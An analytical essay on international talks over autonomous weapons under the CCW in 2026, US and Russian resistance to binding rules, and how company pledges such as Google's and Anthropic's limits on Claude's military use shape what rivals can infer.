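Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, a committee chair proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol would be legally binding on the states that joined it. During the week, Jurist reported that campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

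*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text offered only an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions, to be negotiated by consensus. Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

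The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

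The argument about legal force may matter less to an adversary than it did to the delegates, because none of the CCW's existing protocols provides for inspectors. Armies have largely kept to the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people, probably because they saw little use for such weapons. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons would be a stronger promise than the Political Declaration, but without inspectors it would still be unverified, and many armies want these weapons.

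### Why Washington and Moscow resist

The US has held this view since at least 2017. In a working paper from that year, which the Department of Defense has published, it called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an American paper from November 2026 that gives more detailed reasons. In it, the US argues that states can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate set of laws for the countries that ratified it. The US also says that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

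The argument about speed would be stronger if the US had not proposed five more years of work on the non-binding rules. Rivals also have little reason to rely on rules that Washington can update quickly. The argument about civilians is harder to dismiss. A missile that can recognise a hospital and turn away is better than one that can't, and a badly written ban might forbid both. However, the states that want a treaty mostly propose to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which could still allow such a missile.

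Critics reply that governments wrote the laws of war for people who make judgements, not for machines that sort data. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons may misidentify people and that nobody may be accountable when they do. Stop Killer Robots fears that if diplomats wait, whatever armies do in the meantime will become the rule.

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that Russia, the US, India and Turkey all consider existing law sufficient. Russia also says that restrictions are premature until states agree on basic terms, and that exchanging information should be voluntary. It suspects that rich countries would use rules on "responsible" AI to protect their lead.

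Russia's complaint about vague terms has some merit, given how differently governments understand "human control". But in an earlier submission it also rejected "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" as terms with no basis in law, which leaves little for states to agree on. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. A state could choose to limit the weapon's targets, area or running time, with nobody watching the attack. If Russia promised human control on those terms, a neighbour would not know whether an officer approves each strike or only set a time limit beforehand.

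The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) compares Russia's arguments with its conduct in Ukraine. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming can't cut the link and the pilot stays in control until impact. According to the article, Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025 and injured 3,288, up 120% on the year before. A strict promise of human control would not have protected those people, even if Russia had kept it.

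Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states bypass the veto, as some did over cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states left the CCW's talks, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let campaigners take part. 111 states have joined the resulting treaty. The US, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them more embarrassing to use, but it would do little to reassure a country whose main rival had not signed.

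### Promises by companies

Some of the best-known promises about military AI come from private companies, which make much of the software. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video. Thousands of its employees protested when they found out. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract and published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. The promise had lasted about six and a half years, less time than many weapons take to develop.

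In early 2026 the US government objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic did not allow the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Pentagon officials said that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate, and Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for weapons with no human control. Küsters and Conradie (2026) report in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that officials dismissed the safeguards as "woke AI". When Anthropic refused to give way in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that it contained similar limits. Anthropic took the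 government to court.

Küsters and Conradie argue that unilateral limits are defensible only if they come with commitments that other states can verify. Otherwise, they say, the country that accepts the limits bears the burden and gets no matching restraint from its enemies. This seems right for limits meant to influence a rival, but it is less convincing for limits meant to prevent accidents, because a military benefits from not shooting its own troops whatever its enemies do.

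### What a rival can learn from a promise others can withdraw

A company's refusal restricts its government only if no other company will do the work. Suppose five companies could write the software for the coastal drones, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the government has a 67% chance of finding a willing supplier. It could also use a model that anyone can download. Küsters and Conradie say that Russia's military currently depends on such models from other countries, and the model makers' policies can hardly restrain it.

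Enforcement also depends on who runs the software. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, much as SpaceX cut off Russian troops from Starlink. If the military has its own copy on its own network, the company may learn about a violation only from news reports, or not at all.

Even so, a public promise can be useful to a rival, because dropping it gives a warning. Google had to change a public page when it dropped its promise, and journalists noticed at once. If Google then needed a year to turn its models into weapons, a rival would have most of that year to respond. Employees can also give a warning, as they did over Maven, although this works better in countries where they can protest without being imprisoned. But a company can leave its promise on the page while it negotiates a secret contract.

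Governments can also withdraw promises, and how much warning others get depends on the form of the promise. A president can abandon a political declaration without notice. A state that wants to leave the cluster munitions treaty must give six months' notice, as Lithuania did before it left in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Six months would be ample for the neighbour across the strait, which needed only ten days to respond. But a notice period doesn't help against a government that secretly violates a treaty while remaining a party to it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

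The dispute over Claude is hard for a Chinese planner to interpret. Anthropic gave up business and angered its government to keep its limits on Claude's use. That is credible evidence of the company's aims, but the planner cares about the Pentagon's. American officials said that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but they would not accept a supplier's ban on them. A government would have behaved this way whether it secretly wanted such weapons or only objected to taking orders from a contractor.
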